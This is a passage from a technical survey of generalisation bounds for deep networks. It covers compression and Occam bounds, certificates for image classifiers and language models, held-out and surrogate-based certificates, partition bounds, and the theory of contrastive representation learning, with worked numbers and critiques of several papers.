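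The last step is to measure the training error of the rounded network, because the bound applies to that network, not the unrounded one. Using 8,000 numbers instead of 4,000 would raise the added term from 24 points to 34, so it is worthwhile only if it lowers the training error by more than 10 points. Comparing the rounded network with an ordinarily trained one on other data would also show how much accuracy is lost to compression.

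### Noise stability

The idea that compressibility could explain generalisation in deep networks gained ground with *Stronger generalization bounds for deep nets via a compression approach* (Arora, Ge and colleagues, 2018). They added Gaussian noise to the input of one layer of a VGG-19 image network trained on CIFAR-10. The noise had 10% of the input's norm, and its effect shrank rapidly as it passed through the higher layers.

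A layer can damp noise relative to its signal. In the running example, let W be a 512 × 512 weight matrix with ten singular values of 1 and the rest 0. If we add noise with variance ‖x‖² in every coordinate to an input x, the squared length of the noise is on average 512 times that of x. If x lies in the ten directions that W preserves, W leaves x unchanged but keeps only ten of the noise's 512 components, so this ratio falls to 10. If x points in a random direction, W shrinks the signal and the noise alike, and the ratio stays at about 512. A network is therefore stable to noise when the input to each layer lies mostly in the directions with that layer's largest singular values. Arora and colleagues measure this with the layer cushion, the smallest value of ‖Wx‖/(‖W‖‖x‖) over the training examples, where x is the layer's input and ‖W‖ is the Frobenius norm.

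Compressing a layer disturbs its output. If we assume that later layers magnify the disturbance as much as their spectral norms allow, we get back the spectral-norm bound of Neyshabur, Bhojanapalli and Srebro. If the disturbance instead behaves like random noise, later layers damp it, and we can compress each layer much further. Suppose the compressed network has q parameters with r possible values each, and its scores on the training examples stay within γ of the original's. Then Arora and colleagues prove that

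error of compressed network ≤ margin error of original + O( √(q·ln r / n) )

This bound was orders of magnitude tighter than earlier norm-based bounds and also tighter than parameter counting. However, *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds at the ImageNet Scale* (Zhou, Veitch and colleagues, 2018) lists it as vacuous on both MNIST and ImageNet.

### Certificates for image classifiers

Zhou and colleagues used standard compression tools on LeNet-5 and bounded its error from the compressed size. They kept 1.5% of its 431,000 weights, rounded them to 16 shared values, and stored the values and positions in 8.1 KiB. Because the network still worked with noise on these weights, part of that description was unnecessary. Deducting it left an effective size of 6.2 KiB and an error bound of 46% on the ten MNIST digits. Because of this deduction, the bound applies to the network with random noise on its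 weights.

For ImageNet they compressed a MobileNet, a network designed for phones, from 5.9 MiB to an effective 350 KiB. The compressed network misclassified 35% of the training images, and its certified error bound was 96.5%. The square-root form would have added about 90 points to the training error and exceeded 100%, but they used a form that, like the kl form, always stays below 100%. Since any bound of this form is below 100%, the useful comparison is with the 99.9% error of random guessing among 1,000 classes.

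Zhou and colleagues estimated that a network with 10% training error and 30% test error would get a sharp bound if it fitted in 30 KiB. The kl form of the bound would then limit its test error to about 32%. They also proved that a training procedure that tends to overfit must produce networks with long descriptions on average. They trained a 56-layer network on CIFAR-10 with different fractions of random labels. Every version kept its training accuracy when half its weights were removed. When more were removed, accuracy fell faster in the versions trained on more random labels.

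Training in a random subspace gave much shorter descriptions. The best MNIST network of Lotfi and colleagues compressed to 0.38 KB, and their ImageNet network to 46 KB. The last column of the next table gives certificates for networks that started from weights trained on another data set, so their descriptions only have to encode the change from those weights.

| Data set | Random guessing | Zhou and colleagues | Lotfi and colleagues | Starting from a pretrained network |
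|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 90% | 46% | 11.6% | 9.0% |
| FashionMNIST (clothing) | 90% | 91.6% | 32.8% | 28.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 90% | 100% | 58.2% | 35.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | 99% | 100% | 94.6% | 81.3% |
| ImageNet | 99.9% | 96.5% | 93.5% | – |

With shuffled CIFAR-10 labels, the error bound was 100% for every size of subspace. Networks trained in small subspaces couldn't fit the labels, and the descriptions of those trained in large subspaces were longer than the training data.

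The ImageNet result is less impressive than it looks, because most of the 93.5% certificate comes from training error. By the kl form, that certificate and a compressed size of 46 KB imply that the compressed network misclassifies roughly 73% of its training images. The description length adds the other 20 points or so. Even with ten times as many images, a network with the same training error and size would have a certificate of about 81%.

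Training the starting network on part of the sample gives much lower error bounds, such as 16.6% on CIFAR-10 and 40.9% on ImageNet. Lotfi and colleagues found that almost all of the tightness comes from the held-out examples, as it does with PAC-Bayes priors trained this way.

### Language models and what counts as an example

A language model predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word, from the text before it. Its loss is usually −log₂ p bits, where p is the probability it gave to the token that came next. GPT-2 chooses among about 50,000 tokens, so a uniform guess has a loss of 15.62 bits per token.

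The Occam bound needs independent examples and a bounded loss. *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) treats each document as one example, with the average loss over its tokens, because the tokens within a document depend on each other. It bounds the loss by mixing the model's predictions with a uniform guess. With a 10% weight on the guess, no token can have a loss above 18.9 bits, and a token the model was sure of has a loss of 0.15 bits instead of 0. The added term in the bound is multiplied by the range of the loss, about 19 bits.

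When documents are too long for the model to process at once, people often cut them into chunks. Chunks drawn at random from a fixed collection are still independent, but the guarantee then covers only that collection, not new text from the same source.

To keep the description short, they trained GPT-2 models from scratch, writing the change to each weight matrix as a product of two thin matrices whose entries lie in a random subspace. They checked the training loss on only 10,000 documents, which costs about 0.2 bits in the bound. For GPT-2 Small, with 124 million weights, the results in bits per token were:

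| Model | Certificate | Loss on validation text |
|---|---|---|
| Compressed | 12.12 | 10.53 |
| Ordinarily trained | 70.76 | 4.35 |
| Uniform guess | – | 15.62 |

The certificate is valid and beats guessing, but it applies to a poor model. A loss of 4.35 bits corresponds to giving the right token a typical probability of 1 in 20, and a loss of 10.53 bits to 1 in 1,500. Lotfi and colleagues acknowledge that the compressed model often writes ungrammatical text. Certificates for four larger models, of up to 849 million weights, were between 11.95 and 12.10 bits, so they varied little with size among those four.

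A document of 1,000 tokens counts as only one example here, although it contains far more information. *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (2024) counts each token instead, which allows a description 1,000 times longer for the same added term. The tokens don't have to be independent, because the difference between the loss on the next token and its expected value given the preceding text averages zero, and Azuma's inequality extends Hoeffding's to sums of such differences.

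The token-level bound covers the average loss on newly drawn next tokens for the passages in the training text, whereas the document-level bound covers new documents. Because the token-level bound allows longer descriptions of the network, it has made certificates possible for models as large as LLaMA 2, but the models must still be compressed.

### Fine-tuning with verifiable rewards

The compression bound works better for fine-tuning, because the pretrained model can be part of the decoder. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu, Alur and Kang, 2026) applies to language models that learn from automatic checks of their answers, such as unit tests for programs. It treats each prompt as one example and gives a lower bound on the model's accuracy on new prompts.

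The model samples its answers, which adds a second source of randomness, but a standard trick separates this randomness from the model. Sampling from the model's probabilities is equivalent to adding a random number from a particular distribution to each token's score and picking the token with the highest total. If we draw all these numbers in advance, the answer is a fixed function of the prompt, the numbers and the model, so the Occam argument applies.

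Zhu and colleagues first trained a large update to Qwen3.5-4B, a model with 4 billion weights. They then trained a "student" to imitate the result by adjusting only 3,984 numbers, which they rounded to five values. Their formula gives these costs at 95% confidence:

| Task | Training prompts | Bits in the update | Points subtracted from measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 456,285 | 7,726 | 10.9 |
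| Programming | 504,885 | 3,426 | 7.7 |
| General knowledge | 438,908 | 3,710 | 8.3 |
| Database queries | 2,544,390 | 7,987 | 6.0 |

Every certificate exceeded the model's measured accuracy before fine-tuning by 9 to 51 points. The students kept 84–97% of the accuracy of the models they imitated, so people might use the certified model.

The bound assumes that the training prompts are independent, but the database prompts cover only 16,583 databases, with about 150 prompts each. If prompts about the same database are closely related, the number of independent examples may be closer to 16,583, and the penalty would rise from 6 points to more than 40. The bound also assumes that the base model did not depend on the training prompts. The mathematics questions come from a collection published in 2024, and Qwen3.5 came out in 2026, so its pretraining could have included them.

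### Counting sparse features

Another approach leaves the weights alone and counts the features in a model's activations. A sparse autoencoder is a network that rewrites the activations of a layer as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026), in *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs*, insert one into layer 6 of GPT-2 Small, with at most 64 features active per token. They record which of the 24,576 features in the dictionary appear in a calibration text. This pool contains 24,399 features. They then test the model on 70,000 other sequences of 32 tokens and add up the following terms:

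| Term | Bits per token |
|---|---|
| Loss with the reconstructed activations | 7.37 |
| Difference from the original model's loss | 0.22 |
| Allowance for inputs that use features outside the pool | 0.20 |
| Price of choosing the pool | 6.96 |
| Sampling error | 0.09 |
| Certificate | 14.84 |

The bound is below the 15.62 bits of a uniform guess. It holds if neither the model nor the autoencoder trained on the test sequences, apart from a small sampling correction that Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal leave out. But nearly half of the bound is an artefact of how they count pools.

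The certificate includes a penalty for the choice of pool, calculated from a standard upper limit on the logarithm of the number of possible pools, which is 24,575 here. The true logarithm is about 1,046, because choosing 24,399 features out of 24,576 amounts to choosing the 177 to leave out. Using the true value reduces the penalty from 6.96 bits to 1.4 and the certificate to about 9.3. The penalty should be zero, however, because the pool came from separate calibration text and so was fixed before the test.

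This leaves an ordinary held-out test. Applying Hoeffding's inequality directly to GPT-2's loss on the same sequences would add less than 0.1 bits. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal concede that this is tighter, but they argue that their bound explains generalisation through the sparsity of the model's features. Their results don't support that explanation, because the pool contains 99% of the dictionary and the limit of 64 active features per token doesn't appear in the bound. A model that had memorised its training text would get the same penalty for a pool of the same size.

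### The network that the certificate covers

The main objection to compression bounds is that they certify the compressed network, while people usually want to deploy the original. The guarantee doesn't carry over just because the two networks agree on the training examples. If a compressed network is certified to have at most 10% error, a second network could give the same answers on all 50,000 training inputs and the opposite answers everywhere else. The certificate would still hold for the first network, but the second would be wrong on about 90% or more of new inputs, provided new inputs rarely repeat the training ones.

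Arora and colleagues point out that their theorem has this limitation, except when the two networks give similar scores on every possible input. They suggest closing the gap by showing that noise stability on the training data implies noise stability everywhere, but leave this for future work. *Compression Implies Generalization* (Grønlund, Høgsgaard and colleagues, 2021) later extended their bounds to the original network. This supports noise stability as an explanation of generalisation, but it doesn't make a vacuous bound tight enough to be useful.

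For the bounds with useful numbers, the relation between the original network and the compressed one remains largely open. Lotfi and colleagues raised it as an open question in 2022, and Than and Phan describe it as generally uncontrolled. For GPT-2 Small, the two networks have validation losses of 4.35 and 10.53 bits. A practitioner can avoid the problem by deploying the compressed network when it is accurate enough, as with Zhu and colleagues' student networks. Otherwise, they need fresh inputs to measure how often the two networks disagree, as Bazinet and colleagues do.

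## Using held-out data, a frozen encoder or a simpler stand-in model

Most PAC-Bayes and compression certificates cover a modified network. Examples not used in training can certify the original network, because the calculation uses only its predictions. With 10,000 such examples, Hoeffding's inequality guarantees with 95% confidence that the true error is at most 1.2 percentage points above the measured error. This margin is the same at every error rate, as in the square-root PAC-Bayes bound, and a kl form is tighter for accurate networks.

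### The kl test-set bound

Suppose the true error were q. The chance that m fresh examples show an error rate of R̂ or lower, for R̂ below q, is at most exp(−m·kl(R̂‖q)), where kl is the distance between error rates from the PAC-Bayes theorem. The certificate is the largest q that keeps this chance at δ or above, which is the largest q with

kl( R̂ ‖ q ) ≤ ln(1/δ) / m

For 10,000 examples, the right-hand side is 0.0003. If the network misclassifies 4.7% of them, kl(0.047‖q) reaches 0.0003 at q = 5.2%, so the certificate is 5.2%.

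The number of errors follows a binomial distribution, so a computer can also find the chance exactly instead of bounding it. Bazinet and colleagues use this version and point out that no tighter bound can exist. The next table compares the three methods for 10,000 fresh examples:

| Measured error | Hoeffding | kl | Exact binomial |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.2% | 0.03% | 0.03% |
| 1% | 2.2% | 1.3% | 1.2% |
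| 4.7% | 5.9% | 5.2% | 5.1% |
| 20% | 21.2% | 21.0% | 20.7% |

The kl form helps most when errors are rare. For the network that misclassified two of 2,115 handwritten digits, Hoeffding's inequality gives an error bound of 2.8%, the kl form gives 0.36%, and the exact calculation gives 0.30%.

### Nearest neighbours on a frozen encoder

With a frozen encoder, a practitioner can build any head from one part of the labelled sample and test it on the rest. Göring and colleagues use a head that needs no training. It classifies an image by majority vote among the k labelled reference images with the closest feature vectors. They use 80% of the target data as reference images and 20% for evaluation. They try seven values of k and divide δ by seven to account for choosing among them.

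The result is a test-set bound for the nearest-neighbour rule, so its tightness depends on the quality of the encoder's features. DINOv2's features give a measured error of 0.9% and a certificate of 1.4% on CIFAR-10, and 20.9% and 23.1% on ImageNet. A larger encoder doesn't necessarily get a lower certificate. On ImageNet, the certificate is 23.5% for a DINOv2 model with 1.1 billion weights, slightly worse than the 23.1% for one with 304 million. On CIFAR-10, the certificate for a ResNet-18 is 20.1% with pretrained weights and 65.8% with random ones.

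Göring and colleagues' formula has a ln(m+1) in the numerator that a one-sided bound doesn't need. Without it, the ImageNet certificate would be about 22.2%.

These certificates cover the nearest-neighbour rule, so the practitioner has to store the reference features and search them for every prediction. The practitioner can also certify a linear head, either with the same split or with the Rademacher bound for a frozen encoder, which needs no split.

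Of the 3.3 extra points in the gap on ImageNet-V2, 2.9 come from its smaller evaluation set and 0.4 from its higher error rate. With 10,000 evaluation images instead of 2,000, their formula would give a certificate of 40.1% instead of 43.0% for the same measured error of 37.5%.

The rise in the error itself, from 20.9% to 37.5%, has at least two possible causes. The images come from a different collection, and the nearest-neighbour rule has only about 8 reference images per class on ImageNet-V2, compared with 40 on ImageNet. The experiment doesn't separate the two effects.

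### Retraining on all the labels

A practitioner who has held out 10,000 of the running example's 50,000 examples may want to retrain on all of them afterwards, but the held-out certificate doesn't cover the retrained network. Fresh unlabelled inputs can extend it. Whenever the retrained network is wrong, either the first network is wrong too or the two networks disagree, so

error of retrained network ≤ error of first network + rate of disagreement

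Suppose the first network misclassifies 5% of the held-out examples, and the two networks disagree on 3% of 10,000 new unlabelled inputs. With δ split between the two measurements, the kl form bounds the first network's error by 5.6% and the disagreement by 3.5%. Their sum, 9.1%, bounds the retrained network's error. This is higher than the first network's bound, although retraining on more data has probably lowered the true error.

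Göring and colleagues' certificate for networks trained from scratch uses this argument and adds a nearest-neighbour rule. They divide the training set into five folds. For each fold, they train a network on the other four, with the same settings as the full network, and build a nearest-neighbour rule on its features. They then measure three rates:

1. The decoder error is the share of the held-out fold that the nearest-neighbour rule misclassifies.
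2. The decoder–network disagreement is the share of the same fold on which the rule and the fold's network give different answers.
3. The training stability term is the share of fresh unlabelled inputs on which the fold's network and the full network give different answers.

The certificate is the sum of the kl bounds on these rates. Göring and colleagues report the best result over the five folds and seven values of k, and their formula allows for this choice. Their unlabelled inputs are the 10,000 standard test images, which do have labels. The table therefore also shows the kl test-set bound that those labels would give, at the same 95% confidence:

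| Network | Data set | Test error | Test-set bound | Three-term certificate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | CIFAR-10 | 4.7% | 5.2% | 13.0% |
| ResNet-50 | CIFAR-10 | 4.3% | 4.8% | 12.4% |
| Small vision transformer | CIFAR-10 | 12.3% | 13.1% | 31.9% |
| ResNet-18 | CIFAR-100 | 21.2% | 22.2% | 51.1% |
| ResNet-50 | CIFAR-100 | 19.4% | 20.4% | 44.6% |
| Small vision transformer | CIFAR-100 | 37.1% | 38.3% | 99.3% |

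The paper's abstract credits ResNet-18 with the smallest gap on CIFAR-10, 8.0 points, but in the results that gap belongs to ResNet-50.

Most of the looseness comes from adding the rates, because a disagreement counts against the full network even when the network is right and the other predictor is wrong. For the transformer on CIFAR-100, the three terms are 43.7, 20.2 and 35.4 points, which add up to more than the 99% error of random guessing. For ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, the paper gives 5.7%, 1.8% and 1.2%, which add up to 8.7% instead of 12.4%. If these are measured rates, allowances for sampling error raise the total to about 11.7%.

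The method requires five more training runs, which Göring and colleagues acknowledge is a lot of computation at ImageNet scale. In return, the deployed network trains on every labelled example, and the only fresh data needed is unlabelled. But the simpler two-term argument has the same benefits. Whenever the fold's network misclassifies a held-out image, the nearest-neighbour rule either misclassifies it too or disagrees with the network. A bound on the network's own held-out error is therefore never looser than the sum of the first two terms.

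The nearest-neighbour rule also shows where errors arise. Göring and colleagues trained ResNet-18 at widths from 1 to 32 times the standard one, with up to 20% of the labels replaced by random ones. As networks grow, test error can rise to a peak and then fall again, a pattern called double descent. The decoder error fell steadily with width, while the disagreement between decoder and network peaked near the width where the network could just fit its training labels. The peak in test error therefore came from the linear head, while the features kept improving.

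They also trained six-layer networks on photographs of house numbers with a penalty that pushes apart the features of images in the same class. Training accuracy stayed near 100%, but test accuracy fell towards 10%, the level of random guessing. They conclude that class clustering is a cause of generalisation. But the penalty acts on every hidden layer, so it may damage more than the clusters that the nearest-neighbour rule uses.

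### Certifying a network through a surrogate

Bazinet and colleagues replace the fold's network with any predictor h that has a certificate of its own. For a target network f and this surrogate h,

R(f) ≤ R(h) + (bound on how often f and h disagree, from unlabelled data)

The bound holds for any f, including one trained on the same labelled examples used to certify h. The unlabelled inputs must be new to f, and also to h unless the bound includes a penalty for using them to choose h.

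Bazinet and colleagues set aside 10% of the CIFAR-10 training images for validation and another 9,000 to measure disagreement, which leaves 36,000. Their target is a ResNet-18 with a test error of 5.8%. They tried some surrogates with PAC-Bayes and compression certificates, and others that rely on sample compression, where a model depends on only a small part of the training set and the remaining examples act as test data.

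If the practitioner chose that part by looking at the data, the bound has to cover every part they could have chosen. There are about e^11,700 ways to choose 3,600 examples out of 36,000, so even a surrogate with no errors on the other 32,400 would have an error bound of about 30%. If the practitioner chose the part at random, the bound doesn't have to cover the other choices, and the certificate is an ordinary test-set bound.

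The next table gives the certificates for the target networks at 99% confidence. The last row gives the kl bound a practitioner would get by using the labels of the disagreement images, assuming the network's error on them equals its test error.

| Method | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Norm-based bound | 3×10⁸ % | 4×10²¹ % |
| Partition-based bound | 86.6% | 90.6% |
| Surrogate with a compression certificate | 3.5% | 35.1% |
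| Surrogate with a PAC-Bayes certificate | 4.8% | 28.1% |
| Surrogate trained on a random part of the data | 1.8% | 17.4% |
| Test-set bound, using the labels | 0.7% | 6.6% |

The norm-based bound, which Galanti and colleagues derived from filter norms, uses a margin of 1. Bazinet and colleagues attribute its size to cross-entropy, the usual training loss, which keeps increasing the weights. A larger margin γ could only reduce the bound by a factor about as large as the network's scores, which would make no practical difference to a value of 10²¹%.

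A surrogate has to be nearly as accurate as the target to be useful. The fraction of inputs on which the two networks disagree is at least the difference between their error rates, so the certificate exceeds the target's error by at least twice that difference. On CIFAR-10, the compressed surrogate has a test error of 15.0%, 9.1 points above the target's. No certificate based on this surrogate could be much below 24%, and the one obtained is 35.1%.

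Bazinet and colleagues got the best results from the simplest surrogate, an ordinary network trained on a random part of the data. Such a surrogate must not be trained to imitate the target's outputs if the target was trained on the held-out labels, because information about those labels would leak into the surrogate. Compression certificates allow imitation because they hold for every surrogate at once.

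Imitation gave error bounds for DistilBERT and GPT-2, two language models fine-tuned to tell positive from negative Amazon reviews. The surrogates also learned from the unlabelled disagreement set, so the bound counts their description length twice, once for their own error and once for their disagreement with the target models. The bounds for both targets were still below 50%, the error rate of random guessing.

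In the MNIST experiments, the bound varied a lot with fewer than 1,000 unlabelled inputs and improved little beyond that. Harder tasks need more unlabelled inputs. If the networks disagree on 8% of the inputs, the kl form adds 2.9 percentage points with 1,000 inputs and 0.9 with 10,000, at 99% confidence.

The disagreement bound is also useful when neither network has a short description. Practitioners often store a network's weights in fewer bits to make it faster, and need to know how much this can reduce its accuracy. For 4-bit versions of the two review classifiers, Bazinet and colleagues bounded the change in error at about 2 points. Adding this to the original network's test-set bound gives a bound on the error of the 4-bit version, which is the one people will run.

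### Partitioning the input space

Than and Phan use no surrogate model and no data beyond the training set. They divide the input space into K regions and write the risk as the sum, over regions, of each region's probability times its average loss. Their bound allows for the error in estimating the probabilities from the training counts and the average losses from the training losses.

The revised version of their paper covers 30 standard ImageNet networks, with 1,281,167 training images and 200 regions. Every certificate is below 56%, far below the 99.9% error of random guessing, yet Bazinet and colleagues call the partition-based guarantees vacuous. One reason is that they worked with fewer examples. With 200 equally likely regions, the formula adds about 26 percentage points at ImageNet's size and nearly 90 at 50,000 examples. With 20 regions, it adds about 54 at 50,000 examples. They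 also used 99% confidence instead of 95%, and ten-class problems, where random guessing has an error of only 90%.

The other reason is the choice of regions. Than and Phan originally defined the regions by clustering the training images. Bazinet and colleagues say this appears to violate the theorem, which requires regions that don't depend on the training set. They got the values in the table above by clustering the separate disagreement images. Randomly placed regions, the only valid option without extra data, gave vacuous bounds.

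Than and Phan state the independence requirement in their revised paper and test three ways of choosing the regions. Random centres in pixel space add 36.7 points to the training error, random centres in the feature space of a pretrained ResNet-18 add 32.0, and centres from clustering the ImageNet validation images add 26.5. If the ResNet-18 was trained on ImageNet, as is usual, its features depend on the training images, so the second choice breaks the requirement again.

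A more serious problem with all of these bounds is that the term they add to the training error can't detect memorisation, because it depends on how the images fall into regions and not on what the network has learned. For each choice of regions, this term is the same for all 30 networks, apart from some table entries that appear to be in the wrong rows.

Zhang and colleagues' ImageNet network fitted 95.2% of random labels, a training error of 4.8%. With random centres in pixel space, the formula bounds its true error at 41.5%, but the true error is 99.9% because random labels can't be predicted. The proof fails where it compares average and training losses in each region, because it treats the training examples as fresh draws even after fixing the trained network, which depends on those examples.

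The theorem holds for a network fixed before the sample is drawn, but in that case Hoeffding's inequality gives a bound only 0.11 points above the measured error at ImageNet's size. All 30 published values are above the measured test errors, but they aren't valid guarantees for networks trained on that sample. The validation images would be more useful as a test set than for defining the partition's regions. For a ResNet-50 with an error of 23.9% on all 50,000 of them, the kl bound is 24.3%, while the best partition gives 39.6%.

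### When the data aren't independent

**Overlap with pretraining data.** Göring and colleagues don't report checking whether DINOv2's pretraining images include any of the evaluation images, although their certificates assume that they don't. A small overlap would make the measured error only slightly too low. If 5% of the ImageNet evaluation images were in the pretraining data and the nearest-neighbour rule classified all of those correctly, the measured error of 20.9% would correspond to 22.0% on new images. If half the images overlapped and were likewise all classified correctly, it would correspond to 41.8%. Evaluating on images made after the encoder's release avoids the problem.

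Overlap can also arise inside a single data set. If the 50,000 examples are frames from 500 videos, a random split puts near-copies of most held-out frames into the training set. Holding out whole videos avoids this. But 100 held-out videos may give little more information than 100 independent examples, for which Hoeffding's inequality adds 12 percentage points to the held-out error.

**Repeated use of a test set.** When a developer designs each model after seeing the previous scores, dividing δ by the number of models isn't enough. One solution is to limit what the developer learns. Suppose that after each of 100 attempts, the developer learns only whether the new model beat the best one so far. There are at most 2^100 possible sequences of answers, so there are at most 2^100 possible final models. Replacing δ with δ/2^100 raises the certificate for a model with 4.7% error on 10,000 test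 examples from 5.2% to 7.7%. If the developer sees exact scores, there are many more possible sequences, so the certificate rises further.

Bazinet and colleagues trained surrogates with hundreds of combinations of settings and reported those with the tightest bounds, but the formula for random subsets doesn't account for this choice. For a surrogate with an error of around 8%, correcting for it would raise the bound by only a few tenths of a percentage point.

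**Unlabelled data from another distribution.** A disagreement bound holds only for inputs from the same distribution as the unlabelled set. Suppose a network and its surrogate disagree on 2% of sharp photographs and 20% of blurred ones. If 30% of the photographs in use are blurred, the true rate of disagreement is 7.4%, but an unlabelled set of only sharp photographs would give an estimate of about 2%.

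Collecting unlabelled inputs where the model is used corrects the disagreement term but not the surrogate's certificate, which still applies to the old labelled data. Changes in the labels are harder to detect. If a hospital changes its definition of an abnormal scan, the two networks agree as often as before, but both may be wrong more often, and measuring that increase requires new labels.

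## Certifying an encoder trained without labels

The certificates so far all rely on labelled examples to measure some predictor's error. Many encoders train on unlabelled data instead, and a common way to do this is contrastive training. For each input x, the anchor, it needs a similar input x⁺, the positive, and k other inputs x₁⁻, …, xₖ⁻, the negatives, which are usually random. With images, the positive is often a second random crop or recolouring of the same picture. Training makes the anchor's score with the positive, φ(x)·φ(x⁺), larger than its scores with the negatives, usually by minimising

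ln( 1 + Σᵢ exp( φ(x)·φ(xᵢ⁻) − φ(x)·φ(x⁺) ) )

A practitioner may want to certify this contrastive loss on new inputs, or the error of a classifier later built on the features. Certifying the classifier is easy with labels, because the encoder can be treated as fixed if its training data did not include the labelled inputs. The theory of contrastive learning is about how much we can infer about the classifier from the contrastive loss before any data is labelled.

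### From contrastive loss to classification loss

Most later work builds on the framework of *A Theoretical Analysis of Contrastive Unsupervised Representation Learning* (Arora, Khandeparkar and colleagues, 2019), which assumes that the data come from hidden classes, such as dogs and trees. An anchor and its positive are two independent draws from one random class, and each negative comes from a class chosen afresh, which may be the same one. The task after training is to tell some of these classes apart.

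Take one negative and the hinge loss max(0, 1 − v), where v = φ(x)·(φ(x⁺) − φ(x⁻)). Fix the anchor and the two classes. The hinge loss is convex, so its average over x⁺ and x⁻ is at least its value at the average v, which has the two class means in place of φ(x⁺) and φ(x⁻). That value is the hinge loss of the mean classifier, a linear head whose weights for each class are the average features of that class. If the two classes coincide, the means cancel and the loss is 1. Writing τ for the probability of such a collision,

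contrastive loss ≥ (1 − τ) · (loss of the mean classifier) + τ

Rearranging this and allowing for the finite sample gives their theorem. With probability at least 1 − δ, the trained encoder satisfies

loss of its mean classifier ≤ ( contrastive loss of φ − τ + Gen ) / (1 − τ)

for every encoder φ in the class. Up to a constant, Gen is R·S/n + R²√(ln(1/δ)/n), where R limits the feature norm and n is the number of triples. S is the encoders' Rademacher complexity before division by n, with a separate random sign for every feature of every input, as in vector contraction.

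With ten equally common classes, τ is 0.1, so the contrastive loss and Gen must sum to less than 0.55 for the bound to beat guessing between two classes. Training without labels doesn't reduce Gen. If the encoders output 512 features with total norm 1 and can match their signs to any pattern, S/n is 3√512 ≈ 68, whereas this hinge loss never exceeds 3.

The theorem covers the average over pairs of classes. On CIFAR-100, Arora and colleagues found that mean classifiers on a contrastive encoder averaged 92.0% accuracy on such pairs, compared with 95.9% for an encoder trained with labels. On all 100 classes at once, with means estimated from five labelled images per class, the contrastive encoder reached 25.0% and the supervised one 67.3%. To train the contrastive encoder, they used the labels to draw positives from the same class, as the theory requires.

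A low contrastive loss is sufficient for a good mean classifier but not necessary, so training can miss a good encoder. Suppose an encoder maps the two points of one class to (1, 3) and (1, −3), and the two points of the other to (−1, 3) and (−1, −3). The class means are (1, 0) and (−1, 0), and the mean classifier has zero hinge loss. But the second coordinate dominates the inner products between individual points, and the contrastive loss is 4.75. A collapsed encoder, which maps every input to the same point, has a contrastive loss of only 1, so minimising the contrastive loss selects it over the first encoder. Arora and colleagues use examples of this kind to show that contrastive training isn't guaranteed to come close to the best encoder in the function class without further assumptions, such as features that concentrate around their class means.

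### The price of more negatives

More negatives usually help in practice, but in Arora and colleagues' bound, Gen grows in proportion to k, the number of negatives. *Generalization Analysis for Contrastive Representation Learning* points out that for a well-known image encoder trained with 65,536 negatives, the bound needs at least 65,536² examples per feature. With 512 features, that is over two trillion examples.

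More negatives also cause more collisions. When classes are equally common and k is much smaller than the number of classes, the penalty for spread within a class grows roughly as k divided by the number of classes. In Arora and colleagues' experiments, accuracy levelled off or fell beyond a certain k.

The first problem comes from the proof, and *Generalization Analysis for Contrastive Representation Learning* removes it. If none of the k score differences changes by more than ε, the logistic loss changes by at most ε, whatever k is, so it is enough to approximate each score difference separately. The proof splits the n examples into nk triples, each with an anchor, a positive and one negative, and bounds the complexity of the encoders on this larger set. The complexity per triple is smaller by a factor of √k, which cancels the √k that the approximation step introduces, so the bound depends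 on k only through logarithms. If the training loss is near zero, the bound also shrinks like 1/n instead of 1/√n.

The theorem's constants are explicit, so we can evaluate it. With 50,000 examples, 249 negatives and features of norm 1, the encoder's term in the bound is at least 210, even for a class that contains only an encoder φ and its negative −φ. The loss can't exceed 7.5. The theorem is useful for understanding how the sample size should scale with k, but the bound is too loose to certify an encoder at this sample size.

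For deep encoders, the same paper's bound contains √L and the product of the Frobenius norms, which is about 31,600 for the encoder in the running example. *Generalization Analysis for Deep Contrastive Representation Learning* (2024) replaces this product with a spectral-norm term and adds a parameter-counting bound that doesn't depend on the number of negatives.

### Reused examples and rare classes

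These bounds assume that the tuples of anchor, positive and negatives are independent. In supervised contrastive learning, which uses labels to pick positives and negatives, practitioners usually build many overlapping tuples from one labelled pool. *Generalization Analysis for Supervised Contrastive Representation Learning under Non-IID Settings* (Hieu and Ledent, 2025) analyses this case with U-statistics, which are averages over all possible tuples from a sample. We can get the same average by shuffling the pool, cutting it into disjoint tuples, averaging over those tuples, and then averaging the results over all shuffles. The tuples within one shuffle are independent, so the usual inequalities apply.

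The pool then counts as fewer examples than it contains. If N is its size and pₘᵢₙ and pₘₐₓ are the shares of the rarest and commonest classes, the effective sample size is

N · min( pₘᵢₙ/2, (1 − pₘₐₓ)/k )

For 50,000 examples in ten equal classes, the effective sample size is 2,500 with 10 negatives and only about 180 with 249. Training on M random tuples instead of all of them adds a term of order 1/√M to the bound. In experiments on MNIST, reusing examples across tuples gave better encoders than using each example once, especially when the pool of examples was small.

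One rare class can ruin this bound. If a class makes up 0.1% of the pool, the effective size falls to 25, although that class hardly affects the average loss. *A Refined Generalization Analysis for Extreme Multi-class Supervised Contrastive Representation Learning* (Hieu and Ledent, 2026) allows less accurate estimates for rarer classes. The number of examples needed then grows with the larger of k and the number of classes, however uneven the class sizes are.

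They also propose an estimator that doesn't treat the classes separately. It allows negatives from the anchor's class, then subtracts an estimate of the effect of these collisions. The number of examples needed grows like k/(1 − τ)², where τ is now the probability that at least one of the k negatives collides. With 1,000 equal classes and 10 negatives, this is about 10, compared with 2,000 in the earlier analysis. With ten classes and 249 negatives, it is astronomically large because a collision is almost certain. The estimator is therefore useful only when there are many more classes than negatives.

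### Why more negatives can help

In the results so far, additional negatives at best do no harm. Li, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Consistency and Generalization of Contrastive Representation Learning*, explain why more negatives help by bounding a different quantity, the loss against the whole population of negatives, with an average inside the logarithm instead of a sum. A finite set of m negatives only estimates that average, and the estimate improves as m grows. For n anchors, the generalisation gap is of order 1/m + 1/√n if every anchor has its own negatives, and 1/√m + 1/√n if all anchors share the same ones. Ignoring constants, the two terms are equal for 50,000 anchors when each has about 224 negatives in the first case, or when all share 50,000 negatives in the second.

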